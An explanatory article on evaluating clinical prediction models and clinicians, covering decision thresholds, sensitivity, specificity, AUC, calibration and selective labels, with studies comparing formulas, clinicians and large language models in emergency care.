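# Clinical decisions made with, without and by predictive models

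## What are the three ways of deciding?

A clinical prediction model is a formal rule that turns data about a patient into a risk, a class or a recommendation. Some are simple, such as the Framingham risk calculator, which uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and blood lipids to estimate the chance of death from cardiovascular disease. Others are neural networks that read X-rays, or large language models that answer questions about a written case. Doctors use them when deciding whom to scan, treat, operate on or send home.

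A clinical decision can be made in three ways. In *unaided judgement*, a clinician decides without seeing the model's output. In *model-assisted judgement*, the clinician sees the output and may accept, adapt or reject it. With the *model alone*, the output is the decision, and no person reviews the case first. Determining which arrangement serves patients best requires evidence, which is hard to get partly because clinicians often never learn whether a decision was right.

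### One patient, three arrangements

A 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and shortness of breath. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) describes how hospitals in the US Veterans Health Administration handle such cases. A physician who suspects pneumonia orders a chest X-ray, whichever radiologist is on call writes a report on it, and the physician then decides about antibiotics in consultation with the radiologist. So even without a predictive model, the decision involves two people. The radiologist mostly estimates whether the patient has pneumonia, and the physician mostly acts on that estimate.

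The radiologist has the image and the patient's chart, which may include the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can change how the radiologist reads the image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is likely to be pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood.

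In the model-assisted version, the same radiologist has all of this plus a set of probabilities on the screen. The model in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Its only input is the image, so it has no data on the cough that the radiologist knows about. Because the radiologist and the network both use the same image, the network's estimate is not a fully independent second opinion.

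When the model decides alone, software compares the network's probability with a cutoff, and a result above the cutoff triggers treatment or a follow-up test without anyone asking about the patient's cough. A manager or developer sets the cutoff in advance for all patients, so the system still depends on a human choice. This arrangement was rare in the early radiology market. Agarwal and colleagues cite a count of 119 algorithmic products on offer in 2020, most of which supported a radiologist and did not act autonomously. Hospitals can also mix the arrangements by sending some cases to the model and others to a clinician, which is called delegation.

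### From a probability to an action

A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, while a decision commits someone to an action. Two doctors can agree that the man has a 20% chance of pneumonia and still disagree about whether to give him antibiotics, because one worries more about missing an infection and the other about giving unnecessary drugs.

Chan and colleagues call the quality of the estimate diagnostic skill and the weighing of consequences preference, and they separated the two using about 4.7 million X-ray cases read by 3,199 radiologists. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also sent more patients home with undiagnosed pneumonia. If they differed only in preference, they would have missed fewer cases, so some of them must have read the images less accurately. Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. A guideline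 that forced every radiologist to the same diagnosis rate could do harm, since a less accurate radiologist has good reason to err on the side of treatment.

Where should the line between treating and not treating fall? Let $p$ be the probability of pneumonia, $c_{FN}$ the harm of leaving a real pneumonia untreated (a false negative) and $c_{FP}$ the harm of treating a patient who does not have it (a false positive). Correct decisions cost nothing. Withholding antibiotics then carries an expected harm of $p \cdot c_{FN}$, and giving them carries $(1-p) \cdot c_{FP}$. Treatment is the better choice when

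$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

The left side is the odds of disease. If a false positive is half as bad as a false negative, the threshold odds are 0.5, and the threshold probability is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold probability is one half.

The calculation can also be reversed to infer people's values from their behaviour. As Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Chan and colleagues estimated that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which implies a threshold of about 13% by the same arithmetic.

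The derivation does not depend on how the model works. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and criticise the habit of choosing the cutoff that maximises a statistical score. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated. At 40%, the surgeon accepts up to three for every two cancers treated. Two hospitals using the same model can therefore choose different operations for the same patient, even if both interpret the probability correctly.

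### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose that some decision-maker, human or machine, has dealt with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had pneumonia. The numbers are invented.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not treated | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the decision-maker treats, here 80 of 100. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the decision-maker does not treat, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Altogether, 890 of the 1,000 decisions were right, whereas treating nobody would have been right for 900.

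Weighting each error by the harm it does makes the options comparable. If a false positive counts half as much as a miss, the decisions in the table cause 20 + 45 = 65 units of harm, against 100 for treating nobody and 450 for treating everybody. If the two errors count equally, the decisions in the table cause 110 units and treating nobody is better, so a sensible user would raise the threshold. Decision curve analysis, a method from Vickers and colleagues, repeats this calculation over a range of plausible thresholds, so that each reader can find the result that fits their values.

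Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so researchers use two other measures to judge the probabilities themselves. One is *discrimination*, which is how well the estimates rank patients who have the condition above those who do not. It is usually summarized by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women.

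*Calibration* is agreement between the stated risks and what happens: of the patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. Good discrimination does not guarantee it. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC does too, yet even a woman at extremely high risk would now fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. For this reason they reject the idea that any particular AUC makes a model "useful". (How well calibrated clinicians and models are in practice is a separate matter.)

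*Augmentation* means that a person with the model does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either alone. If clinicians get 78% of cases right, the model 86%, and clinicians with the model 83%, there is augmentation without synergy, and a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do best to let the model decide alone. A study that doesn't test the model alone can detect augmentation but not synergy.

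### How researchers compare the three

The most common design in imaging is the reader study, in which clinicians assess old cases with and without the model's output and researchers score the answers. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always had the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also had the model's probabilities, the clinical history, both or neither.

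In such studies, readers may remember what they saw in an earlier session. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget. The gap seems to have worked, because readers shifted towards the model's estimate when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. In another version, radiologists read 50 patients first without the model and then with it. Memory of the model's answers could not affect the unaided readings, but this design cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of looking twice.

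The main strength of a reader study is that it compares all three arrangements on the same cases, since the model can also process the images on its own. Its weakness is that the readings don't affect any patient's care, and the readers know this. A short experiment also shows how clinicians use a tool at only one point in time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans after a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. A single-session study could not have detected this drop, although the drop alone does not show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the software or had merely stopped questioning its findings.

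Randomised trials on written cases are a common way to test language models. Researchers give clinicians a description of a patient, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and mark their answers. The researchers know the diagnosis, can include rare diseases and can run the trial quickly. Random assignment lets them fairly attribute any difference between the groups to the model. But whoever wrote the case has already done much of the doctor's work, such as asking about a cough and recognising that it matters. Success on such a case demonstrates reasoning from assembled facts, but does not show how the same clinician and model would do with a confused patient at night. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) raise a broader version of this worry in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Some of the experiments they surveyed used fictional tasks, such as choosing medicines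 for aliens. Such tasks give researchers control over confounding factors, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

In trials with patients, researchers assign individual patients, clinicians or whole wards to care with or without the model, then record treatments, complications and deaths. These trials offer the most direct evidence on whether patients benefit. They are also slow and large, since the outcomes that matter most are often rare, and clinicians who see the model's output for some patients may apply what they learn from it to patients treated without it. Few trials let the model act alone. A null result is also hard to interpret. If deaths do not change, clinicians may have ignored the model, or following it may have caused as many errors as it prevented.

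### What counts as the right answer

Each of these designs needs a *reference standard*, the test, outcome or expert consensus against which researchers score a decision as right or wrong. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, can be seen only on imaging, in chest surgery or at autopsy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to give a probability for each finding in each patient, and counted the finding as present if the average exceeded 50%. They state that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with this panel. Such a standard is reasonable, and US regulators often use similar ones for medical AI. But the panel looks at the same image as everyone else, so it may make the same mistakes, and a reader who is right when the panel is wrong is marked wrong.

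Chan and colleagues used later events, counting a missed diagnosis if a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days. This method can also be wrong, because the patient may have gone to a hospital outside the system or developed the infection after the first visit. It can't be used for patients who got antibiotics, because after treatment it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

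This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decisions under study determine which patients' outcomes are known. It is worst for patients who were never tested. Suppose a woman comes to the same emergency department with a mild cough. The physician thinks she has a cold and sends her home without an X-ray. A model using her vital signs and history puts her risk of pneumonia at 25%. She gets better and never returns, so researchers cannot tell whether she had a cold or a mild pneumonia that cleared up without treatment. If they count her as healthy, they record a false alarm for the model, which may be wrong, and they will make the same assumption about every patient whom a physician chose not to test. If they exclude untested patients, they keep only those whom physicians already suspected of having pneumonia, and lose the group in which a model might catch cases that physicians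 overlooked. An expert panel cannot help either, because it has no image to read.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, address part of the problem by computing the model's recommendation for every case and randomizing whether the decision-maker sees it. A person makes every final decision, so the design can be used even where law or ethics forbids automation.

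The analysis rests on three assumptions. The cases that come with a recommendation must be chosen at random, or at least in a way unrelated to anything relevant once the analysis accounts for recorded characteristics. Every kind of case must have some chance of coming with a recommendation and some chance of coming without one. Showing the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the decision. The analysis also assumes that a recommendation in one case does not influence the next.

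Researchers then judge each decision by what would have happened *without* treatment. Treating a patient who would have stayed well is a false positive. Nobody can observe this for any treated patient, but the difference between the groups is recoverable, as an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows. Clinicians who do not see the recommendation leave 830 patients untreated: 30 fall ill and 800 stay well. Clinicians who see it leave 800 untreated: 20 fall ill and 780 stay well. Misses have gone down by 10. Since chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay well without treatment. The second group has 20 fewer of them among the untreated, so it must have 20 more among the treated. In general,

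$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}}$$

where $TN$ counts the true negatives, the untreated patients who stay well. If a miss costs 1 and a false positive costs $\ell$, the recommendation changes total harm by $-10 + 20\ell$ per thousand patients. It helps when $\ell$ is below one half and hurts when $\ell$ is above it. The total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

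The model alone is harder to evaluate because no group of patients is treated on its recommendations alone. When the model recommends treatment and the clinician withholds it, the records show what happened without treatment. When the model recommends no treatment and the clinician treats anyway, the outcome without treatment is unknown. If this happens with 50 patients in 1,000, the model alone would have added 50 misses if all of them would have fallen ill untreated, or spared 50 people an unnecessary treatment if none would have. The method therefore gives a range for how the model compares with the clinician. Data from both groups help to narrow this range, and it is also narrower when this kind of disagreement is rarer. Researchers can use the same method to evaluate any model that runs on the stored records, including one that nobody used in the trial.

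Ben-Michael and colleagues' data come from courts. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided in 1,891 first-arrest cases whether to demand cash bail, with or without a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a points score built from age and criminal history. The randomisation ran from mid-2017 to 2019, according to a talk by Imai (2025), also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Showing judges the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to their error rate. Decisions based on the score alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did, and so would decisions by Llama 3, a large language model the researchers tried on the same records. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and they have little bearing on whether an image reader helps a radiologist.

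The method can be used in medicine, but its assumptions fit less well there, because a recommendation can affect the outcome other than through the treatment decision. A patient whose physician mentions the computer's alarm may come back sooner, and a nurse who sees the alert may check on the patient more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure is based only on what would happen without the intervention, so a patient who would deteriorate with or without antibiotics counts as correctly treated if given them, even though the drug does nothing for him.

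## When does a model predict better than an unaided clinician?

Psychologists have reported since the 1950s that a formula usually predicts at least as well as a clinician working from the same written facts. But in emergency departments, doctors and nurses who have just seen the patient often predict at least as well as the scores designed to help them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the clinicians had different information and the researchers checked their predictions against different outcomes.

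### Gathering facts and combining them

The debate took its modern form in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies. Meehl distinguished two steps that people often confuse: gathering data, for instance by interviewing a patient or examining a biopsy, and combining the data into a prediction, either in a person's head or by a fixed rule. He compared only the ways of combining data. Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that a nurse's impression that a patient is "withdrawn" can go into a formula like any other fact.

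In 1941, Wittman published a scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, who discussed each patient at a conference, were correct for 52% and 49% of these groups. The psychiatrists' impressions were useful, but the scale combined them better than the staff did.

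Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is decisive but so rare that nobody included it in the equation. Clinicians who override a model often believe they have found a similarly rare and decisive fact, and the evidence on unaided judgement depends partly on how often they are right.

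### Why a crude formula can do better

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, and people do not. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the best weighted sum of the recorded facts has a correlation of $R$ with the outcome, and a clinician uses exactly the right weights but also wavers at random from case to case. The clinician's judgements then have a correlation with the outcome of

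$$r = R\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{sum}}}{V_{\text{sum}}+V_{\text{noise}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{sum}}$ is the variance of the weighted sum and $V_{\text{noise}}$ the variance of the wavering. If $R$ is 0.5 and the two variances are equal, $r$ is about 0.35. A formula that copied the clinician's weights and left out the wavering would keep the full 0.5.

Real clinicians do not use perfect weights either. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. Pathologists rated each biopsy on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. According to Grove and Meehl, formulas with equal weights, or even randomly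 scrambled ones, do remarkably well.

Psychologists have split judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that might reflect insight into unusual combinations of facts. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part correlates with the outcome, so clinicians' intuitions about patterns in the recorded facts don't seem to help on average. This finding does not settle the broken-leg case, because it concerns judgements made from facts that researchers could code, and a doctor at the bedside may know something that is not in the record.

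### Counting the studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the research on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6–16%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), who reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage for statistical methods.

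Grove and Meehl describe a review of 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, that each compared at least one human prediction with one mechanical prediction about the same people. "Mechanical" meant any procedure that always gives the same answer from the same data, from a single cutoff to an early artificial intelligence program. The clinician had to have at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies had more. A method counted as clearly better if its lead was comparable to getting 60% of cases right instead of 50%. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies and the clinician in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The eight studies that favoured the clinician had no field or type of clinician in common. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference.

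Grove and Meehl bluntly answer many objections from clinicians. Some clinicians said they use both formulas and their own judgment, but when a formula and a committee disagree about an applicant, somebody has to decide which prediction to follow. Others said statistics about groups are irrelevant to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. He would be foolish to think the odds don't matter just because he will fire only once. They do concede that group statistics pose a real difficulty, because a patient's estimated risk of suicide, for example, depends on which group of patients one compares him with.

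Clinicians also objected that a formula from elsewhere might not fit their own patients. Grove and Meehl replied that any loss of accuracy would usually be too small to erase the formula's advantage, but this reply has held up less well. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers found 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

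The pooled studies also mix medical diagnosis with predictions of parole violations and bankruptcies, and a missed disease counts the same as a false alarm in an overall accuracy rate. Medical researchers have therefore made their own comparisons of models and clinicians.

### Clinicians who have seen the patient

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which a statistically derived rule and a clinician judged the same patients, for conditions including blood clots, throat infections and broken ankles. The rule did not both miss fewer cases and raise fewer false alarms in any of the 46 comparisons. In 36 of them, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of cases, although the rule raised fewer false alarms in nine of these. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons, and in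 the other two it missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

Much of the difference between clinicians and models comes from the threshold each uses to call a patient positive. In one of the studies, of 607 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung, clinicians had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 76%. The Wells score, a short points score, had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 57% at its lower cutoff. At its higher cutoff the figures were 59% and 78%, almost the same as the clinicians'. The score's higher sensitivity at the lower cutoff therefore mainly reflects a more cautious threshold rather than a better ability to detect clots.

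The clinicians in this review often had some help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons they recorded structured data first, sometimes including the rule's own items, and in five more they had the rule's result. A checklist can make a person's judgement more consistent, much as a formula does, so these studies may understate what rules add to ordinary practice. But many of the researchers who calculated the scores may have known the patients' diagnoses, which would bias the results in the rules' favour.

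Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, checked every research article in a leading emergency medicine journal from 1998 to 2015. Of 131 prospective studies of a decision aid, which could be anything from a blood test to a formal score, only 15 compared the aid with physicians' judgement. They found six more comparisons published elsewhere. The aid outperformed physicians in 2 of the 21 comparisons. Physicians did not necessarily do better in the other 19, because some may have been ties.

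Sepsis provides one of the clearest results in clinicians' favour. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack et al., 2024), 59 emergency physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100 fifteen minutes after a critically ill patient arrived. Across 2,484 encounters, their ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model using the data available at that point and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard points-based scores. The results were nearly the same at 60 minutes.

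A far larger study from Rome found less difference between clinicians and models. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared how well triage nurses and five early warning scores predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, over 361,927 visits. The scores add up points for abnormal vital signs. The nurses' urgency categories had an AUC of 0.872 and the best score, ViEWS, had 0.875, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other four scores did worse than the nurses.

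Methods with similar AUCs can produce different numbers of false alarms, which matters in a busy department. The nurses' most urgent category included 59.5% of the patients who went on to die or need intensive care, along with 12,537 false alarms. Setting ViEWS to catch the same share would have produced roughly 21,500 false alarms. The nurses had an advantage because they could look at the patient as well as the vital signs used to calculate the scores. The researchers excluded the many patients who went home or to a less intensive unit within a day, so the figures do not describe everyone who comes to the department.

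### Patients whom nobody tested

A physician's rating doesn't help when the physician never considered the disease. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for patients whose disease had been overlooked in this way among 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked US hospital. Doctors there tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits, using either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict a test's result using only information available when the patient arrived.

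Judged by the recorded results, the average test doctors ordered was worth its price, at about $90,000 per year of life gained. But testing the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk cost more than $1.3 million per year of life gained, and 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. The model could have identified many of these low-value tests in advance.

Nobody knows what tests on the untested patients would have found, a problem known as selective labels. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume that the model was right about these patients, and they had good reason not to. Taken at face value, its predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, about ten times the number recorded in the same data. In many cases the doctors had been right to disagree with the model. They had information that it lacked,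 such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECG data for the patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blockage among untested patients over the next 30 days. They took 2% as the rate of these events at which existing guidelines call for testing. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk, where 3.3% died. Many patients in that group never had an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, so frailty probably doesn't explain why doctors left them untested.

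A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is almost random. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year, a relative reduction of about a third. For patients as a whole, more testing made no clear difference. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

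This is stronger evidence of medical error than a comparison of AUCs because it depends on what happened to patients, not on trusting the model. It doesn't show that the model should decide alone. The model was better at using a long medical history to find overlooked patients, but without the ECG it greatly overestimated their number.

### Language models reading the record

Traditional formulas require someone to choose and code the facts, whereas a large language model can read the notes as written. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. The table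 gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when there was least to go on. By admission the differences were no longer statistically significant.

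*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists what the model and the internists read. At triage they had the nurse's note, the vital signs and the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. Later they also had the treating doctors' examination findings and reasoning, laboratory results and written reports of scans. Neither the model nor the internists met the patients, saw images or could hear how distressed someone sounded. This made the comparison fair, but it did not test the model against the emergency doctors who were treating the patients. It also covered only people sick enough to be admitted. Emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment now and who can go home, and a list of diagnoses isn't enough to decide that.

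The model's results on written cases were mixed. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview, an early release of the same model, had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference tools. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, it scored 97%, against 74% for physicians, but the gap could be due to chance because there were so few cases. It was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. These models date from late 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do as well or better.

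Other language models have also done well on real emergency cases. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* covers 154 emergency patients treated at a Chinese university hospital between January and May 2025. DeepSeek-V3 identified the main diagnosis in 90% of cases and ChatGPT-4o in 86%, while 15 junior emergency physicians averaged 77.5%.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the information available to clinicians and models explain much of the disagreement. Dawes and colleagues noticed in 1993 that in the medical studies favouring clinicians, the doctor had examined the patient and the formula had only part of the findings. In one of them, an intensive care specialist predicted better than APACHE-II, a score for the severity of critical illness. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed such judgement in predicting who would survive to leave hospital. A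 formula can thus sometimes use what a doctor notices at the bedside, if somebody records it. The newer evidence fits the same pattern. The physicians who predicted sepsis better than the machine-learning model had seen their patients, whereas the internists who did worse than o1 had only the same text as the model.

The comparison also depends on which outcome is predicted. Unlike death, a diagnosis of sepsis at discharge is partly a doctor's opinion, and the emergency physician's early suspicion may have influenced it. In Bonadia and colleagues' study, the nurses predicted admission to intensive care better than all five scores, but predicted death within 24 hours worse than four of them. One reason may be that patients are more likely to be admitted to intensive care if a nurse has labelled them urgent. Another, which Bonadia and colleagues find plausible, is that nurses look for patients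 whom quick treatment can still help, which excludes some dying patients. If so, a score that predicts death better is not necessarily a better guide to who should be seen first.

Some studies count a decision as correct if it matches what other doctors did. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, GPT-4-turbo, an older model, matched the recorded decision on whether to admit a patient in 43–58% of 1,000 emergency visits, depending on the prompt. A resident physician matched it in 83%. The gap is large, but this scoring would mark a model wrong for sending home a patient whom the hospital had admitted unnecessarily.

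Results also depend on which clinicians the researchers choose. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares three language models with two doctors on questions about prenatal diagnosis. All three models had higher overall accuracy than the attending physician, who got 80% right, but none matched the more senior chief physician on the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Two doctors are far too few to represent their ranks, but the example shows that a claim that a model outperforms "physicians" can easily depend on which physicians it was compared with. The same caution applies to the 15 junior doctors in the Chinese study.

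A model's inputs may already contain a clinician's judgement, which complicates the comparison. Doctors order a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, when they suspect a heart attack, so the order itself predicts heart attacks whatever the result. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from earlier research on white blood cell counts. Patients with abnormal counts survived longer, on average, than patients with normal counts from tests taken at unusual hours, such as the middle of the night, when a doctor who orders a blood test is probably worried.

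Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions to see how well doctors' early decisions predict outcomes. The networks had demographic and admission details and the list of items billed on the first day, such as scans and drugs, but no test results, vital signs or notes. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The two figures come from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough. Still, what doctors chose to do was enough to achieve most of the full-record model's performance. A hospital could use such a model to plan its beds, but a doctor would learn little from a warning that mostly reflects their own orders.

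Mullainathan and Obermeyer reduced this problem by leaving out everything recorded after triage. For a model that runs throughout a hospital stay, researchers can discard the predictions made after clinicians began to act. Yang and colleagues report that when researchers did this for the early Epic sepsis model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, about the same as guessing. A similar check on an updated version lowered its AUC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. These drops only roughly measure how much a model relies on clinicians' actions, because removing the later predictions also changes the mix of patients. But a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors suspect anything needs results from before clinicians began to act, for the version of the model it plans to use.

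## How accurate are the probabilities that clinicians and models give?

Most of these comparisons used the AUC, which measures only how well a clinician or model ranks patients. But a decision threshold applies to the probability itself, so a model that ranks patients well can still lead doctors to treat the wrong people if its probabilities are too high or too low.

Suppose doctors treat a disease when its probability is above 20%, which implies that they consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A model gives each of 100 patients a risk of 30%, but only 15 of them have the disease. Doctors who trust the model treat all 100, including 85 who do not need it. If each unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm, this causes 85 units, whereas treating nobody would have caused 60, four for each of the 15 missed cases. Doctors would have treated nobody if the model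 had given the correct risk of 15%. The model's AUC would not show that its risk estimates were too high.

QRISK2 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of both models on 2 million UK patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, so a health service that chose the model with the higher AUC would treat almost twice as many men.

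### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. *Mean calibration*, the least strict, requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of disease. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, failed this test when Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more cancers among the 894 women than it had predicted. A model could pass by giving every patient the average risk, so the test detects little beyond a general tendency to predict too high or too low.

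*Weak calibration* also requires that the risks be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Researchers check this by fitting the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's risk and $p$ the risk that patients turn out to have. The *calibration slope*, $b$, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has learned random noise in its training data. With a slope of 0.63 and $a$ equal to 0, patients given a 90% risk really have a risk of about 80%, and patients given 10% have about 20%. To find the *calibration intercept*, researchers fix $b$ at 1 and estimate $a$, which should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average.

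*Moderate calibration*, the usual sense of calibration, means that predicted and observed risk match at every level. A doctor who applies a threshold needs this kind of calibration. Researchers check it by plotting predicted against observed risk, which can show that a model's predictions are too high in one range and too low in another. A precise plot needs a lot of data, and one suggested minimum is 200 patients with the disease and 200 without.

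*Strong calibration* means that the predicted risk is correct for every combination of the characteristics in the model. Suppose a model includes sex but predicts a 20% risk for both men and women, when the true risks are 30% for men and 10% for women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the model is moderately but not strongly calibrated. Real models are unlikely to be strongly calibrated, but researchers can at least check calibration in the main subgroups.

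The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower is better. For a prediction of 80%, the squared difference is 0.04 if the patient has the disease and 0.64 if not. The score is useful for comparing models on the same patients, but not across populations. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the disease and 0.09 when a tenth do.

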